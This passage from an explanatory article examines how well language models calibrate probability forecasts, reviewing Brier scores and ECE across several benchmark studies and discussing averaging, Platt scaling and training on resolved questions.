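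Most published calibration figures are for older models. Lu's reliability diagrams show that models were typically overconfident in 2025, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B was nearly certain of some events that happened only about half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated at probabilities up to about 70% and overconfident above that. Most models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance.

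Changing the prompt could reverse the error. Lu also asked the models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. With this prompt, two Claude Sonnet models assigned a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

Lu's comparison of Brier scores doesn't show that experts were more accurate than the models. Lu concluded that the experts were far more accurate, with a score of 0.0225 compared with 0.135 for o3, but the experts' figure is the median over questions and o3's is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, on a smaller set of questions.

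*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, and reported ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. He concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

GPT-5.2's figure is misleading, however. The prompt asked for an answer and then for the probability that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. It evidently stated its confidence in its own answer instead, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B seem to have made the same mistake on many questions.

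It is fairer to compare each model's average confidence in its answers with its accuracy:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst, so these results are weak evidence that reasoning harms calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instructions, and its ECE of 0.120 was about twice what chance alone would produce with 300 questions. Its Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.241 earned by always stating the base rate.

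In Li and colleagues' Polymarket study, Claude Opus's main weakness on the later events was low resolution. Miscalibration was only a small part of its error, since perfect recalibration would have lowered its Brier score only from 0.193 to about 0.181.

The four Claude models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. Qwen2.5-32B about matched it, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse. The base rate was hard to beat in one respect, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes of the same questions. The models also had no news, market prices or web search, so these scores are weak evidence of what a full forecasting system can do.

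### Averaging and adjusting forecasts

A model's forecast can change a lot from one run to the next. When Kevin Murphy ran BLF five times to forecast whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging several runs reduces this noise.

Averaging runs can also make forecasts underconfident. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two runs find independent pieces of evidence that each raise its chance to 70%. Together, the two pieces would raise the chance to about 84%, but the average of the two runs is still 70%. If both runs had used the same article, 70% would be right.

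A developer who thinks the average is too timid can push it towards 0 or 1 by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. For an average of 0.7 and a multiplier of 1.5,

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.847, \qquad 1.5 \times 0.847 = 1.271, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.271}} = 0.78.$$

An average of 0.3 would become 0.22, and 0.5 would stay the same. If events with an average forecast of 0.7 happen 78% of the time, changing the forecast to 0.78 improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0066. If they happen 70% of the time, the change makes the score worse by the same amount. Developers therefore choose the multiplier from past forecasts, as in Platt scaling, which can also move all the forecasts up or down.

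The AIA Forecaster, which Rohan Alur and co-authors described in 2025, uses this kind of correction. It also runs several news searches and has a supervising model resolve disagreements between the resulting forecasts. On questions from busy betting markets, it was less accurate than the market prices. A combination of its forecasts and the prices was more accurate than the prices alone, so its forecasts contained some information that the prices did not.

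Kevin Murphy tested the parts of BLF separately in a backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions. In BLF, the model keeps a running summary of the evidence and a current probability, and updates both after each search. The table shows how each change affected the Brier Index. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Change to the system | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
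|---|---|---|---|
| Remove web search and data tools | −9.2 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Remove web search only | −8.4 | −0.7* | −4.6 |
| Do all searches at once | +1.7* | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| Remove the running summary | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Use one run instead of five | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Add the market price | +7.1 | +0.2* | +3.7 |

Access to information affected the score most. On market questions, removing web search lowered the score by 8.4 points, and adding the market price raised it by 7.1. Overall, web search helped much more than the data tools, since removing it alone caused most of the loss from removing both. Averaging multiple runs gave a smaller but reliable gain, most of which came from the first three.

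Platt scaling made no significant difference to the full system, which suggests that BLF's forecasts had little of the simple over- or underconfidence that it can correct. The paper's abstract lists calibration among the significant gains, but in these tests calibration clearly helped only a simpler version without search. BLF could also pull its averages towards 50%, but on these questions it did best without this adjustment.

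The full BLF system scored 85.2 on market questions, compared with 81.5 for the market price. It was the only system in the comparison that clearly beat the price. However, the system's developer ran this test as a backtest, so a live contest would be stronger evidence.

Averaging works less well when forecasters make the same mistakes. In the Polymarket study, the squared errors of different Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later events, so combining those models would cancel little of their error. Adding weak forecasters can also make an average worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the ten best.

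### Training on resolved events

Developers can also train a model on questions with known outcomes. If the model gives a probability $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the reward can be $-(p-y)^2$, the negative of the Brier score. Unlike RLCR, this method needs no extra reward for right answers, because a forecaster can't choose the outcome.

The difficulty is that a single outcome is a noisy guide. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model could say either 60% or 70%. If the event happens, saying 70% earns 0.07 more, but if it doesn't happen, saying 70% earns 0.13 less. The better forecast therefore gets the lower reward 30% of the time, and its average advantage is only

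$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01.$$

Training needs many resolved questions to pick up such a small difference, and the events they cover must not all depend on the same cause. Every news article the model reads in training must predate the outcome, or the model will learn to look for leaked answers instead of weighing evidence. Li and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Turtel and co-authors in which training on Polymarket questions narrowed but didn't close the gap with superforecasters.
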